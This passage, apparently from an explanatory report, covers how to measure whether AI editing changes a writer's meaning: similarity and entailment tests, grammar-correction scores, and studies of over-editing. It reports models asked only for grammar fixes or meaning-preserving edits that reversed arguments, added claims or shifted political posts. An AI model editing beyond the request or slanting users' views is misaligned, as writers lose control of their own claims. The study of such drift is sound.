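If a measure compares only the words two sentences contain, "the benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks" and "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" get the maximum score of 1. Any cutoff that allows a harmless rewording therefore also allows an edit that reverses the verdict.

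Learned embeddings do better than word counts. They account for word order and can place "cut" near "reduce", so their scores for these sentences would differ. But they compress each passage into one vector, so two texts about the same rule, accidents and cities can score as similar even if one favors the rule and the other opposes it. Adding or removing one "not" affects the score even less in a long essay. A high similarity score is good evidence that two texts share a topic, but not that a particular claim survived.

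Low similarity is also hard to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues compare embeddings of whole essays before and after editing, and a large shift can come from new vocabulary as well as new claims.

Some published studies come close to testing embeddings on small changes. Kashefi and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the purpose of an edit from embeddings of the old and new wording. It distinguished surface changes from content changes with 92 percent accuracy for sentences and 89 percent for phrases. On the more detailed labels for phrases, it scored 0.83 out of 1 for word usage but only 0.35 for "precision" edits such as "mainland China".

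The score may be low partly because the collection had only 147 such phrases. A version with additional features and data augmentation, which makes extra training examples from existing ones, reached 0.86. Kashefi and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on phrases labeled nearly every revised sentence a content change, probably because content edits in its training data were longer, at nine words on average against five. A detector that relies on length will miss short changes of substance, such as replacing "may" with "will".

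BERTScore, another common measure, compares embeddings of individual words in context, again by cosine similarity. It still averages over the text, so many well-matched words can hide one bad match. Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues (2024) found in *EDITEVAL*, a benchmark for text editing, that the usual editing measures, including BERTScore, do not always correlate well with each other.

### Testing whether each version implies the other

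One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first would have to accept the second. An entailment model takes a pair of texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To check an edit, software runs the model on the original and edited versions, once in each direction. If each version entails the other, they make the same claim.

"Will reduce accidents in many cities" implies "may reduce accidents in some cities", at least if "may" means only that something is possible, but the second doesn't imply the first. Each substantive change in the overstepping version strengthens the sentence in this way, so a checker that tests only whether the edited text implies the original will accept that version. Testing both directions exposes the problem and shows which version claims more. The reworded version should pass both tests, provided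 the model treats "for now" as equivalent to "yet".

In a longer text, the software must first match each old sentence with its new counterpart. In an example from Zhang and Litman, a student rephrased a sentence and put two new ones in front of it, and a character-by-character comparison wrongly treated all three as a revision of the original. An entailment test on that match would detect added content but would not show whether the rephrased sentence had kept its claim.

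The test also raises false alarms. If a writer asks an assistant to correct a wrong percentage, the new figure should contradict the old one, but the test flags the contradiction anyway. Entailment also applies only to statements that can be true or false. Changing "Could you send the figures?" to "Send the figures" alters how the writer treats the reader, but neither sentence makes a claim that the model can compare.

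### Asking a model directly

A model can also read both versions and classify the edit. Du and colleagues trained one on 3,254 of their labelled edits and tested it on 364 others. It found 69 percent of the meaning-changed edits, but only 44 percent of the edits it flagged had that label. Today's much larger models would very likely do better. But the labels are part of the difficulty, because if people agree only moderately about which edits change the meaning, even an excellent detector will seem to make mistakes.

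A current language model needs no such training, only the original, the edited text and a question. In their 2026 survey, Lan and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage for labelling edits, and list cost, reproducibility and inconsistent output among the drawbacks. The question "Do these two texts mean the same?" leaves the model to decide how much difference is too much and to give one verdict on what may be 50 edits. It is better to ask the model to list each edit, quote the words before and after, and state what a reader would believe from each version. Its answers are then short enough for a person to check.

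A judge may also have the same biases as the model that made the edits. If both treat "show" as an improvement on "suggest", the judge will approve the editing model's mistake. Developers can measure this by planting changes in otherwise unedited texts. They might change "may" to "will" in 50 passages, delete a "not" from another 50, and replace a word with a harmless synonym in 50 more. They can then count how many of the first 100 changes the judge reports and how many of the synonyms it wrongly objects to.

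## Measuring how much was changed

Judging the meaning of every edit is slow, so researchers in grammatical error correction mostly count edits. They compare a system's edits with a reference correction, a version of the text that a person corrected beforehand. The count is repeatable and shows when a system changes far more than a person would, but it is much less useful for telling whether the extra changes did any harm.

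### Scoring edits against a reference

The scoring software first aligns the original with the system's output, pairing the words that stayed the same. Wherever the two texts differ, it records an edit, consisting of the old words and the new ones. It then compares these edits with the reference edits, and counts an edit as correct if it replaces the same words with the same text as a reference edit. The system's other edits count as superfluous, and any reference edits it didn't make count as missed.

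Extracting the edits is hard because the same change can often be described in more than one way. In *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Dahlmeier and Ng (2012) give the example of a system that changed "feeds word into" to "feeds a word into". The annotator had made the same correction but recorded it as replacing "word" with "a word". The scorer used at the time recorded the system's edit as inserting "a", found no such insertion in the reference, and marked a good correction wrong.

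Dahlmeier and Ng's scorer, MaxMatch (M2), considers all the shortest ways of turning the original into the output. It can merge neighboring edits with up to two unchanged words between them. It then picks the set of edits with the most matches in the reference. For one system in an earlier competition, M2 counted 155 correct edits, while the old scorer had counted 141.

*Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017) introduced the other common tool, ERRANT, which extracts a system's edits without using the reference. Its alignment favors pairs of words that share a part of speech or a dictionary form, and about 50 rules then sort the edits into 25 types, such as spelling, noun number and verb tense. It processes the reference in the same way, so both sets of edits follow the same conventions. Bryant et al. also found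 that M2 scores are slightly too high, because M2 can merge two wrong edits that are close together and count them as one mistake.

ERRANT's types help a teacher see which errors a system handles well, but they describe an edit's grammar, not its effect on the claim. The verb-tense type includes modal verbs, so changing "may" to "will" gets the same label as changing "eats" to "ate". Changing "suggests" to "shows" is labeled a verb replacement, as is the harmless change from "reduce" to "cut".

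### Precision, recall and F0.5

Precision (P) is the share of the system's edits that were correct. Recall (R) is the share of the reference edits that the system made. Researchers usually combine the two into one score:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. The software adds up the edits across a whole test set before calculating P and R, so a sentence with many edits counts more than one with few.

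*The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2014) replaced F1, which weights precision and recall equally, with F0.5 for scoring competing correction systems. In the paper's worked example, a system makes one of three needed corrections and no other edits, so its precision is 1, its recall is 1/3 and its F0.5 is 0.71. If another system made all three corrections and six unnecessary edits, its precision would be 1/3, its recall 1 and its F0.5 0.38. Both systems would have an F1 of 0.5.

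Ng and colleagues gave precision more weight than recall because people accept a grammar checker only if its suggestions are highly accurate, and a wrong correction is worse than a missed one. The argument is stronger for a chat model, which makes its changes without waiting for the writer to accept them.

Take the minimal version of the traffic sentence as the reference. It has three edits, to "suggest", "accidents" and "it's". The overstepping version makes six edits, and only "accidents" and "it's" match. "Show" repairs the verb but isn't the word in the reference, so it counts as superfluous and "suggest" counts as missed. Precision is therefore 2/6, or 0.333, and recall is 2/3, or 0.667:

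F0.5 = (1.25 × 0.333 × 0.667) / (0.25 × 0.333 + 0.667) = 0.370

Now suppose another assistant returns this:

> The results indicate that the new rule may cut accidents in some cities, but I do not believe it's worth the price yet.

This version also makes six edits, and the same two match the reference. The other four are near-synonyms ("indicate", "cut", "believe" and "price") that barely change the writer's claim. Its F0.5 is again 0.370, so four harmless synonyms lower the score exactly as much as four changes of meaning.

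A system that returns the sentence untouched has made no edits, so its precision is 0 divided by 0, and scorers have to assign a value by convention. Its recall is 0, which makes its F0.5 zero too. The overstepping version therefore scores higher than the unedited sentence, though a writer might prefer a sentence with three small errors to one with a forecast the data can't support.

### Edit distance

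Edit distance is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, and it needs no reference. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a figure between 0 and 1. The table applies both measures to the traffic sentence, counting "it's" as one word and each punctuation mark as a word. For the reworded version, each inserted or deleted phrase counts as one edit, though a real scorer might divide the phrases differently.

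| Version | Edits | Correct edits | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/25 = 0.12 |
| Overstepping | 6 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.370 | 6/25 = 0.24 |
| Four synonyms | 6 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.370 | 6/25 = 0.24 |
| Reworded | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.429 | 13/26 = 0.50 |

The reworded version keeps the writer's claim, yet it is about twice as far from the original as the overstepping version. Nearly half of that distance comes from moving "in some cities", because moving three words counts as three deletions and three insertions. A large distance suggests that the writer has a lot to reread, but it doesn't reliably show whether the edit changed their claim.

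Some distance between the original and the edited text is also necessary. Three of the 25 words in the traffic sentence had to change, so only the distance above 0.12 is excess. Researchers who study code repair can subtract the necessary part exactly, because they can know the smallest correct fix in advance. For prose, the necessary part depends on whose correction they use as the reference.

### The test sets and their scores

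Much of the research on English relies on three collections of sentences.

| Test set | Sentences | References | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2014 | 1,312, from 50 essays by 25 students in Singapore | Two, correcting errors | F0.5 from M2 |
| BEA-2019 | 4,477, from 350 essays by 334 writers | Five, correcting errors | F0.5 from ERRANT |
| JFLEG | 747, from learners' essays | Four, correcting for fluency | GLEU |

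The CoNLL-2014 essays cover only two topics, genetic testing and social media. In *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, Bryant, Felice and colleagues (2019) wanted more variety, so they gathered essays on about 50 topics, including some by native speakers. The references for their test set are not public, so developers upload their system's output to a website, which returns the score.

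When a sentence has several reference corrections, ERRANT compares the output with each annotator's complete set of edits and keeps the most favorable result. An annotator can also record that a sentence needs no change.

GLEU, the usual score for JFLEG, counts the short sequences of words that the output shares with the reference, without extracting edits. It subtracts for sequences the system kept from the original when the reference changed them. This suits fluency edits, which can spread so far across a sentence that no single edit matches the reference. GLEU also gives credit for words correctly left unchanged, so a system that changes nothing will usually score above zero over a whole test set.

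Some scores use no reference. The Scribendi score uses a language model to estimate how probable the original and the corrected sentence are. A correction earns a point if it is more probable than the original and still resembles it closely, and loses a point otherwise. An unchanged sentence scores 0.

Scribendi gives no credit for sentences left unchanged, which matters for anyone who wants restraint. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the BEA-2019 development sentences, with and without extra training on corrected essays. The version without the training had a far lower F0.5, at 0.46 against 0.66, but a higher Scribendi score, at 0.68 against 0.52. A likely reason is that the trained version left more sentences unchanged. This seems likelier than the paper's explanation, Scribendi's penalty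 for extensive corrections, because the version without the training is the one more likely to have rewritten too much. In four models tested by Karpo and Chernodub, Scribendi scores also fell almost steadily as the models made fewer edits.

### Text with little or nothing to correct

The most direct test of over-editing is to give a system error-free text. Any correction it makes is then unnecessary, so evaluators don't have to agree on which correction was right.

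Results are similar on nearly error-free text. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) tested the same small models on JFLEG, BEA-2019 and CWEB-G. CWEB-G consists of sentences from websites and has the fewest errors of the three datasets. The table shows precision in percent before they applied their remedy.

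| Model | JFLEG | BEA-2019 | CWEB-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 72.5 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 65.6 | 52.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 76.7 | 54.8 | 36.0 |

Part of the difference arises because JFLEG's references allow fluency edits. But precision would fall on cleaner text even if a model behaved the same way on every text. In an invented example, a model corrects 80 percent of errors and makes one needless edit per 100 words. In a text with ten errors per 100 words, it makes eight good edits for each needless one, so its precision is 0.89. In a text with one error per 100 words, it makes 0.8 good edits for each needless one, and its precision drops to 0.44. Developers therefore can't promise careful writers the precision they measured on learners' essays.

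Another simple measure is the share of sentences a system leaves unchanged. When Karpo and Chernodub gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the BEA-2019 development sentences one at a time, it left 34 percent unchanged. With large batches, it left about half unchanged. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 44 to 81 percent.

In the training portion of the same collection, about 31 percent of sentences had no errors, according to figures in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*. A model that leaves 81 percent unchanged must therefore be missing many errors, and its recall did fall. The 34 percent looks about right, but a model could reach that total by leaving the wrong sentences unchanged. Karpo and Chernodub also counted the sentences with six or more edits, which is a better way to find wholesale rewriting than averaging across all sentences.

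### Many valid corrections, few references

The main objection to scoring against references is that most sentences have several good corrections and a reference contains only one. Ng and colleagues had two annotators correct the CoNLL-2014 essays independently, then scored each annotator's corrections against the other's, as they would score a system's. The first annotator got an F0.5 of 45 out of 100, and the second got 39. One had made 2,397 corrections and the other 3,331. They agreed only moderately on which words needed correcting, with a kappa of 0.43.

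Ng and colleagues took those scores as an upper limit for any system. Models have since passed it, and the best one in Karpo and Chernodub's tests reached 67 on the same sentences. The higher score doesn't show that the model edits better than either annotator, because it could match either of the two references, while each annotator had only the other's to match. Developers can also tune a system to the habits of a particular set of annotators.

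References contain mistakes too. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* reports finding some by accident. A Llama model, asked only to restore normal spacing in the reference sentences, made other changes in 6.5 percent of the BEA-2019 development set. A manual check found that 81 percent of those changes fixed real errors that the annotators had left in, such as a doubled "and". The paper estimates that at least 5 percent of the references are wrong. A system that fixes such an error loses points for it. About 13 percent of the model's changes were faulty, which is also over-editing, since the model's only job was the spacing.

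More references help. In Ng and colleagues' competition, the University of Cambridge's system scored 24 against one annotator, 31 against the other and 37 when it could match either. But the number of valid versions of a sentence grows quickly with the number of errors. A sentence with three errors, each with two good corrections, has eight good versions. Five annotators can't supply all eight, and the scorer doesn't combine one annotator's first correction with another's second.

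Competitors in the same contest could also propose alternative answers, which the original annotators then judged. With the accepted answers counted, every team's score rose, and the system from Columbia and the University of Illinois went from 37 to 46, overtaking Cambridge's. But the teams that had proposed alternatives tended to gain most, so Ng and colleagues advised later researchers to leave the alternatives out.

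A more thorough method builds the reference from the system's own output. A person compares the output with the original and corrects only what is still wrong, so any edit they leave unchanged counts as correct. Labib and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores rose by 20 to 40 points once the references allowed for any valid correction.

On the traffic sentence, this method separates the two versions that tied. Someone correcting the overstepping version would restore "may", "some" and "yet" and replace "show" with "suggest", so its F0.5 would stay at 0.370. Someone correcting the version with four synonyms might find nothing wrong, and its score would then rise to 1. That is fairer for judging whether the sentence is correct and faithful. But if the writer asked only for errors to be fixed, the four synonyms were unnecessary changes, and the new score doesn't penalize them. Whoever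 corrects the output therefore needs to know what the request allowed. Someone also has to correct each system's output separately, which removes most of the convenience of automatic scoring.

Labib and colleagues examined 1,730 edits in which their trained GPT-4o differed from the reference. Two other language models judged which correction was better, and people decided only the cases where the models disagreed. GPT-4o's correction was judged better in 36 percent of cases, the reference in 26 percent, and the two equally valid in the rest. So about 74 percent of the edits that didn't match the reference were judged at least as good as it.

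This is good evidence that F0.5 underrates a trained system, but weaker evidence about an ordinary chat model, which hasn't had that training and rewrites more freely. The judges also chose between two corrections rather than deciding whether the writer's wording needed correcting.

### How well the scores match human judgment

Researchers check a score by seeing whether it ranks corrections the way people do. A common benchmark is SEEDA, a collection of human comparisons between the outputs of 12 correction systems. A second setting adds two sets of fluent rewrites. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tests many scores in both settings, including its own score, SURE. Another, SOME, is a model trained on human ratings of grammar, fluency and meaning.

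The first two columns of figures show how closely each score's ratings of whole systems follow people's ratings. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none, and a negative figure means the score tends to rate systems higher when people rate them lower. The last two columns show how often the score ranks the same sentence in a pair as better as people do.

| Score | Systems, 12 only | Systems, with rewrites | Pairs, 12 only | Pairs, with rewrites |
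|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | 0.24 | −0.66 | 59% | 52% |
| GLEU | 0.24 | 0.54 | 66% | 63% |
| Scribendi | 0.62 | 0.60 | 74% | 71% |
| SOME | 0.89 | 0.93 | 78% | 77% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 0.93 | 78% | 77% |
| SURE | 0.93 | 0.97 | 81% | 81% |

ERRANT's correlation with human ratings fell to −0.66 when two sets of rewrites were added to the other twelve sets of corrections. People liked the rewrites, but their ERRANT scores were very low, and two extreme points can change a correlation a lot across so few systems. When Ryu and colleagues compared only the rank order, the correlation was −0.31. The sentence pairs are stronger evidence. When one sentence came from a system that rewrites and the other from a traditional correction system, ERRANT's scores matched human judgments in 42 percent of cases, and SURE's in 72 percent.

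How well automatic scores match human judgments also depends on how researchers turn each into a ranking. In human evaluations, people compare outputs, and TrueSkill, a rating method borrowed from games, turns the comparisons into a ranking. Automatic scores are usually just averaged. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) reports that most of these scores agree better with human rankings when TrueSkill is applied to them too, so earlier studies had underrated them. Scores based on edits still had trouble with fluent rewrites. *gec-metrics* (2025), which presents a shared software library for these scores, found that they follow broad human preferences but separate systems of similar quality poorly.

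Newer scores are trained directly on human preferences. *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) describes a small open model that picked the sentence people preferred in 84 percent of SEEDA pairs. Language models used as judges can do about as well, depending on the model and what it is asked to judge. GPT-4 agreed with people on 78 percent of pairs, and on 82 percent when its instructions focused on fluency. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, ranked the 12 systems almost at random in one version of the test, with a correlation of 0.08.

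The gain from asking GPT-4 about fluency suggests that these human preferences reward fluency. Davis and colleagues mention two earlier studies, each with a small sample of 100 sentences, in which raters also preferred GPT models' output because it was more fluent. None of these raters had written the sentences. If they found the reworded traffic sentence more natural than the minimal one, a score that matched their preferences perfectly would rank it higher, even for a writer who had asked only for the errors to be fixed. For that writer, ERRANT's low scores for rewriting and its count of superfluous edits are more useful than a score that predicts which sentence strangers would like best.

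## What happens to meaning when only light edits are requested

The scores in the previous section are mostly for single sentences, so they don't show whether a whole essay still makes the argument its writer intended after an assistant corrects it. An ideal test would have current models correct only the grammar in finished texts by many writers, and have people judge every edit. The closest published study uses 86 student essays, but its results need careful reading because some of the edits labeled "light" went beyond light editing.

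### Eighty-six essays revised by students and by models

Abdulhai and colleagues used student essays on self-driving cars that Kashefi and colleagues had collected. The students wrote their first drafts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after receiving written feedback from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model) to compare each model's revision with the student's.

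They used five instructions. Two asked for new content, by expanding the essay or completing it from its first paragraph. The table shows the other three.

| Name in the study | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |

The name "minimal" is misleading. The paper describes these revisions as making only necessary corrections, but according to the appendix, the model was prompted to rewrite the text, so rewording every sentence would have followed the instructions. The "minimal edits" results are therefore about rewriting at a constant length, and only the grammar results are about light editing.

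### How much of the wording changed

To measure changes in vocabulary, Abdulhai et al. used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares how often each word occurs in two texts and ignores word order. Let P(w) be the share of the first text's words that are the word w, Q(w) the share in the second text, and M(w) the average of the two. Then:

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w))

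The result is 0 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no words in common.

The minimal version of the traffic sentence has 23 words, and the synonym version replaces four of them. Words that both versions use equally often add nothing to the divergence. Each of the four old words and four new ones adds 1/46, so the divergence is 8/46, or 0.17. When two texts have the same length, the divergence can be read as the share of words replaced. Changing only "may" to "will" gives 0.04, and swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" gives 0.

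Even under the "minimal" instruction, the models changed far more of the wording than the students did. The students' own revisions centered on 0.2 to 0.3, while the models, given the expert's feedback, averaged 0.570 (Claude Haiku), 0.576 (Gemini) and 0.616 (GPT-5 mini). The charts label these averages "mean distance", which usually refers to the square root of the divergence. If they are square roots, the models replaced the equivalent of 32 to 38 percent of the words and the students less than a tenth. If they are plain divergences, the models replaced more than half and the students 20 to 30 percent. Claude's average was higher under the "minimal" instruction than under the general one (0.476), which would be expected if "rewrite" is a stronger request than "revise".

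Counts of parts of speech showed a similar pattern. Under the "minimal" instruction, the models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives than the drafts and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns. The students' revisions changed most categories by less than 5 percent. When asked for general revision, the models raised adjectives by 57 to 90 percent and cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, so the "minimal" instruction reduced these changes only a little.

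These measures are better at detecting rewording than changes of argument. In a first draft, one student wrote that they were wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one. In the revision, the student argued that society shouldn't popularize them at all, partly because they would eliminate jobs. The student deliberately made a large change to the claim, but word frequencies and pronoun counts aren't designed to detect it.

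### The results for grammar edits alone

The appendix reports how far the essays' embeddings moved, on average, under the grammar instruction. The figures have no natural unit, so they are useful only for comparison. Without feedback, the shift was 0.010 for Claude Haiku, 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. When the prompt included the expert's feedback, the shift was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini.

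Abdulhai et al. repeated the measurement with a second embedding model, which has a different scale. Grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.039 and 0.051. Their "minimal" rewrites moved them by 0.24 to 0.35, roughly five to nine times as far.

The models clearly did respond to the word "grammar". Abdulhai et al. write in their abstract that grammar edits significantly alter meaning, referring to the runs with feedback. Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so even in those runs the shift could come partly from smoother phrasing, and one has to read the edits to see whether the claims changed.

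### What the grammar edits did to the claims

The worst published example is the Claude Haiku edit, quoted earlier, that swapped the perks and cons of self-driving cars. The student's preceding sentence said that phasing in the cars "would cause lingering tension". Neither sentence contains a grammatical error, so the correct edit was no edit. Claude made these changes across the two:

| Change | Effect on the claim |
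|---|---|
| "Perks" and "cons" become "benefits" and "drawbacks" | None, though the tone is more formal |
| The two sides of the comparison swap places | The reason now supports the cars |
| "Perhaps" disappears | A tentative verdict becomes definite |
| The transition will now "last until production costs are reduced" | A new prediction |
| America must wait "until we can implement them efficiently" | A new condition for accepting the cars |

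The edited sentence gives a reason for accepting the cars but keeps the verdict that America is not ready for them. An attentive reader would probably notice the contradiction. The lost "perhaps" and the new condition are easier to miss because the sentence still reads well. If the expert asked when the country would be ready, that feedback might explain the two additions, but it can hardly explain the swap.

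Abdulhai et al. also print GPT-5 mini's grammar edits of three complete essays. None of the edits reverses the student's position, but all three change claims that the student had left alone when revising.

| In the student's draft and revision | In GPT-5 mini's grammar edit |
|---|---|
| Self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" | They are "likely to be more of a hindrance", and only "in the near term" |
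| There are "upwards of 33,000 fatalities" a year | There are "roughly 33,000 fatalities" |
| Self-driving cars "would be electric" | The benefits follow "if self-driving cars are electric" |
| Traffic incidents "could eventually cease" | The cars "could substantially reduce" crashes |

Most of these edits make a bold claim more cautious. A teacher might well prefer them, but they aren't grammar corrections, and their effects accumulate. The student called the cars a hindrance, but the edited essay ends by recommending "cautious, well-regulated testing" of them, a recommendation found in neither of the student's own versions.

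The expert's feedback probably prompted some of the additions. When revising that same essay, the student and GPT-5 mini each added an explanation of what a hacker could do to a car. In another essay, the student and the model both expanded the passage on objections to the cars. If the expert had asked for these changes, the prompt was contradictory, because it combined a request for a grammar revision with a list of improvements to the content. A user who pastes in a reviewer's comments may want the assistant to act on them, so some apparent over-editing could be a reasonable reading of a confusing request. But a request to add objections would not explain changing "upwards of" to "roughly".

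### Which conclusions survive

The study is also limited to essays on one topic and to three small, inexpensive models from 2025 or earlier. (The Claude model is labeled 3.5 Haiku in the paper's charts but Haiku 4.5 in its sample essays.) It has no professional copyeditor for comparison. The students were rewriting their own arguments in response to feedback, which is a different job from correcting someone else's grammar.

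The finding about rewriting is solid. When asked to rewrite an essay at the same length, all three models replaced much more of its vocabulary than the students did when revising, and they moved the essays in a similar direction. The examples also show that a model asked to fix grammar can still change hedges, figures or even the direction of an argument, at least when the prompt includes feedback on content. They don't show how often this happens, since Abdulhai et al. chose the examples and didn't count changed claims across all 86 essays.

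The evidence is weakest for the paper's suggestion that the models steered essays towards supporting self-driving cars, because it comes from reading selected edits rather than measuring each edited essay's position. In the full essay by the skeptical student, GPT-5 mini's grammar edit softened the student's opposition but didn't remove it.

Abdulhai et al. did measure people's positions in a separate trial of writing with a model. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write without a model and letting the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Among those who relied on it heavily, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher than in the group without a model. But the 55 chose how much to use it, and 28 of them used it for little or none of their text. Heavy users may therefore have differed from the others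 to begin with, for instance by caring less about the question. The trial also didn't test light editing, so it provides little evidence about what happens when someone writes an essay and then asks a model to fix its commas.

### The Oxford and Potsdam study of political posts

In July 2026, news outlets reported that AI editing tools were changing the political views expressed in users' writing. Christian Daily International's *AI editing tools could shift public opinion by quietly rewriting users' words*, which relays a report in The Guardian, describes a post tagged "#climatechangehoax" that a tool rewrote to call for "#ClimateAction". The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) reports the finding that models "consistently changed the direction of posts" even when told to preserve their meaning.

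*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, tested nine models on 13 contested topics. The editing test used Twitter posts that people had already labelled as for or against a position. The models had a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning", and each request asked them to improve the post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version.

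None of those is a request for light editing. The models also had a standing instruction to keep posts to two or three sentences, and many of the originals have only one, which could easily lead a model to add something. The study is a good test of whether "keep the meaning" preserves a text's meaning during heavier editing. That should be possible, since a livelier post can still support the same side.

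To score the results at scale, Tsirtsis et al. built classifiers from five embedding models. These score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), based on whether it is closer to the average post on one side or the other. The main analysis excludes posts that changed sides and measures whether the rest moved. With Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, posts moved towards "in favor" on every topic except atheism, where they moved towards religion. Other models showed broadly similar patterns.

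The appendix reports how often posts did change sides. The table compares Gemma with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026.

| Topic | Gemma, against to in favor | Gemma, in favor to against | Luna, against to in favor | Luna, in favor to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
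| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

The University of Oxford's wording is too strong, because on most topics, most posts stayed on their original side. But Luna's rates are still high for a tool told to preserve meaning. If nearly one anti-feminist post in five really changes sides, a user who posts the result without reading it will regularly say the opposite of what they think.

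It's harder to judge how many of these reversals are real. The classifiers put 86.6 percent of the human-written posts on the correct side, but only 81.6 percent of those about feminism. Random mistakes wouldn't produce such a lopsided pattern, but systematic ones might. If posts against feminism tend to be ruder, a politer version could look more like support even if it made the same point. The score also reflects how confident the classifiers are, which isn't the same as how strongly the writer feels. One religious post read "He became a slave to the cross that men could go free!" A model reworded it as a reflection on sacrifice and redemption, and its score moved from 0.165 to 0.052, although both versions express the same faith.

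Some edits clearly reversed the writer's position. For example, a Llama model turned a message of encouragement tagged "#AbortionIsMurder" into one tagged "#ProChoice". Tsirtsis et al. also found that telling Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views shifted its edits in the expected direction, so the scores respond to political slant. They acknowledge that human judges would be a useful check on the classifiers, and until someone runs that check, the direction of the bias is better established than its size.

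The warning about public opinion comes from a mathematical model. In it, people repeatedly average the opinion they started with and the opinions they see in other people's AI-edited posts. In a simple version, where everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly spread, the final shift in average opinion is the bias of a single round of editing multiplied by:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

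λ is the weight people give to their starting opinion, and m is the weight an edit leaves on the writer's own view. With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. In simulations on the structure of a real Twitter network, the shift reached 8.9 times the initial bias. These are predictions about simulated people, and Tsirtsis et al. did not measure a change in anyone's opinions.

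Press accounts also mention Grok, the model built into X. Tsirtsis et al. tested how it explains posts about abortion, not how it edits them, so the results don't show whether its edits preserve meaning.

### Models that preserve the text

Some tests show very little drift. NC-Bench's *Text Editing*, an online leaderboard, scores 200 models on 18 editing scenarios, with separate marks for transformation, preservation and structural integrity. The average preservation score is 95.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8 each reach 100 percent in at least one setting. Among later models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 99.9 percent with reasoning turned on, Grok 4.7 scores 99.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 98.9 and GPT-6 Sol scores 98.8.

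The models from the essay study also score well here, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 99.6 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 98.7 and GPT-5 mini at 97.5. Models that altered students' claims under one set of instructions can therefore leave text alone under another. The user's request and the rest of the prompt probably matter at least as much as which of these models is used.

Among weaker models, the choice matters more. Six models appear both on the leaderboard and in the study of political posts:

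| Model | Posts against feminism that changed sides | Preservation score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 59.4% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.7% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.8% | 97.6% |

The two models with the lowest preservation scores reversed the most posts, and the one with the highest reversed the fewest, but the scores only loosely match the number of reversals. Gemma 3 27B preserves text almost as well as Luna on the leaderboard but reversed more than twice as many posts. A model that is good at leaving a passage untouched can still slant it when a user asks for something livelier.

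Newer models don't always score higher on preservation, either. At the medium reasoning setting, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 93.0 percent for preservation, against 98.5 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, though it does better on transformation, with 98.1 percent against 96.6. Claude Opus 4.5 has a perfect preservation score but only 93.1 percent for transformation. A writer who wants only the commas fixed would be better served by Claude Opus 4.5, even though GPT-6.1 Sol scores much higher across the whole benchmark.

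With only 18 scenarios and so many scores close to 100 percent, small gaps between the leading models mean little. An average can also hide the errors that matter most to a writer. For example, a model that changed one "may" to "will" in a 500-word essay would still preserve 99.8 percent of the words.

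## What happens to the writer's voice

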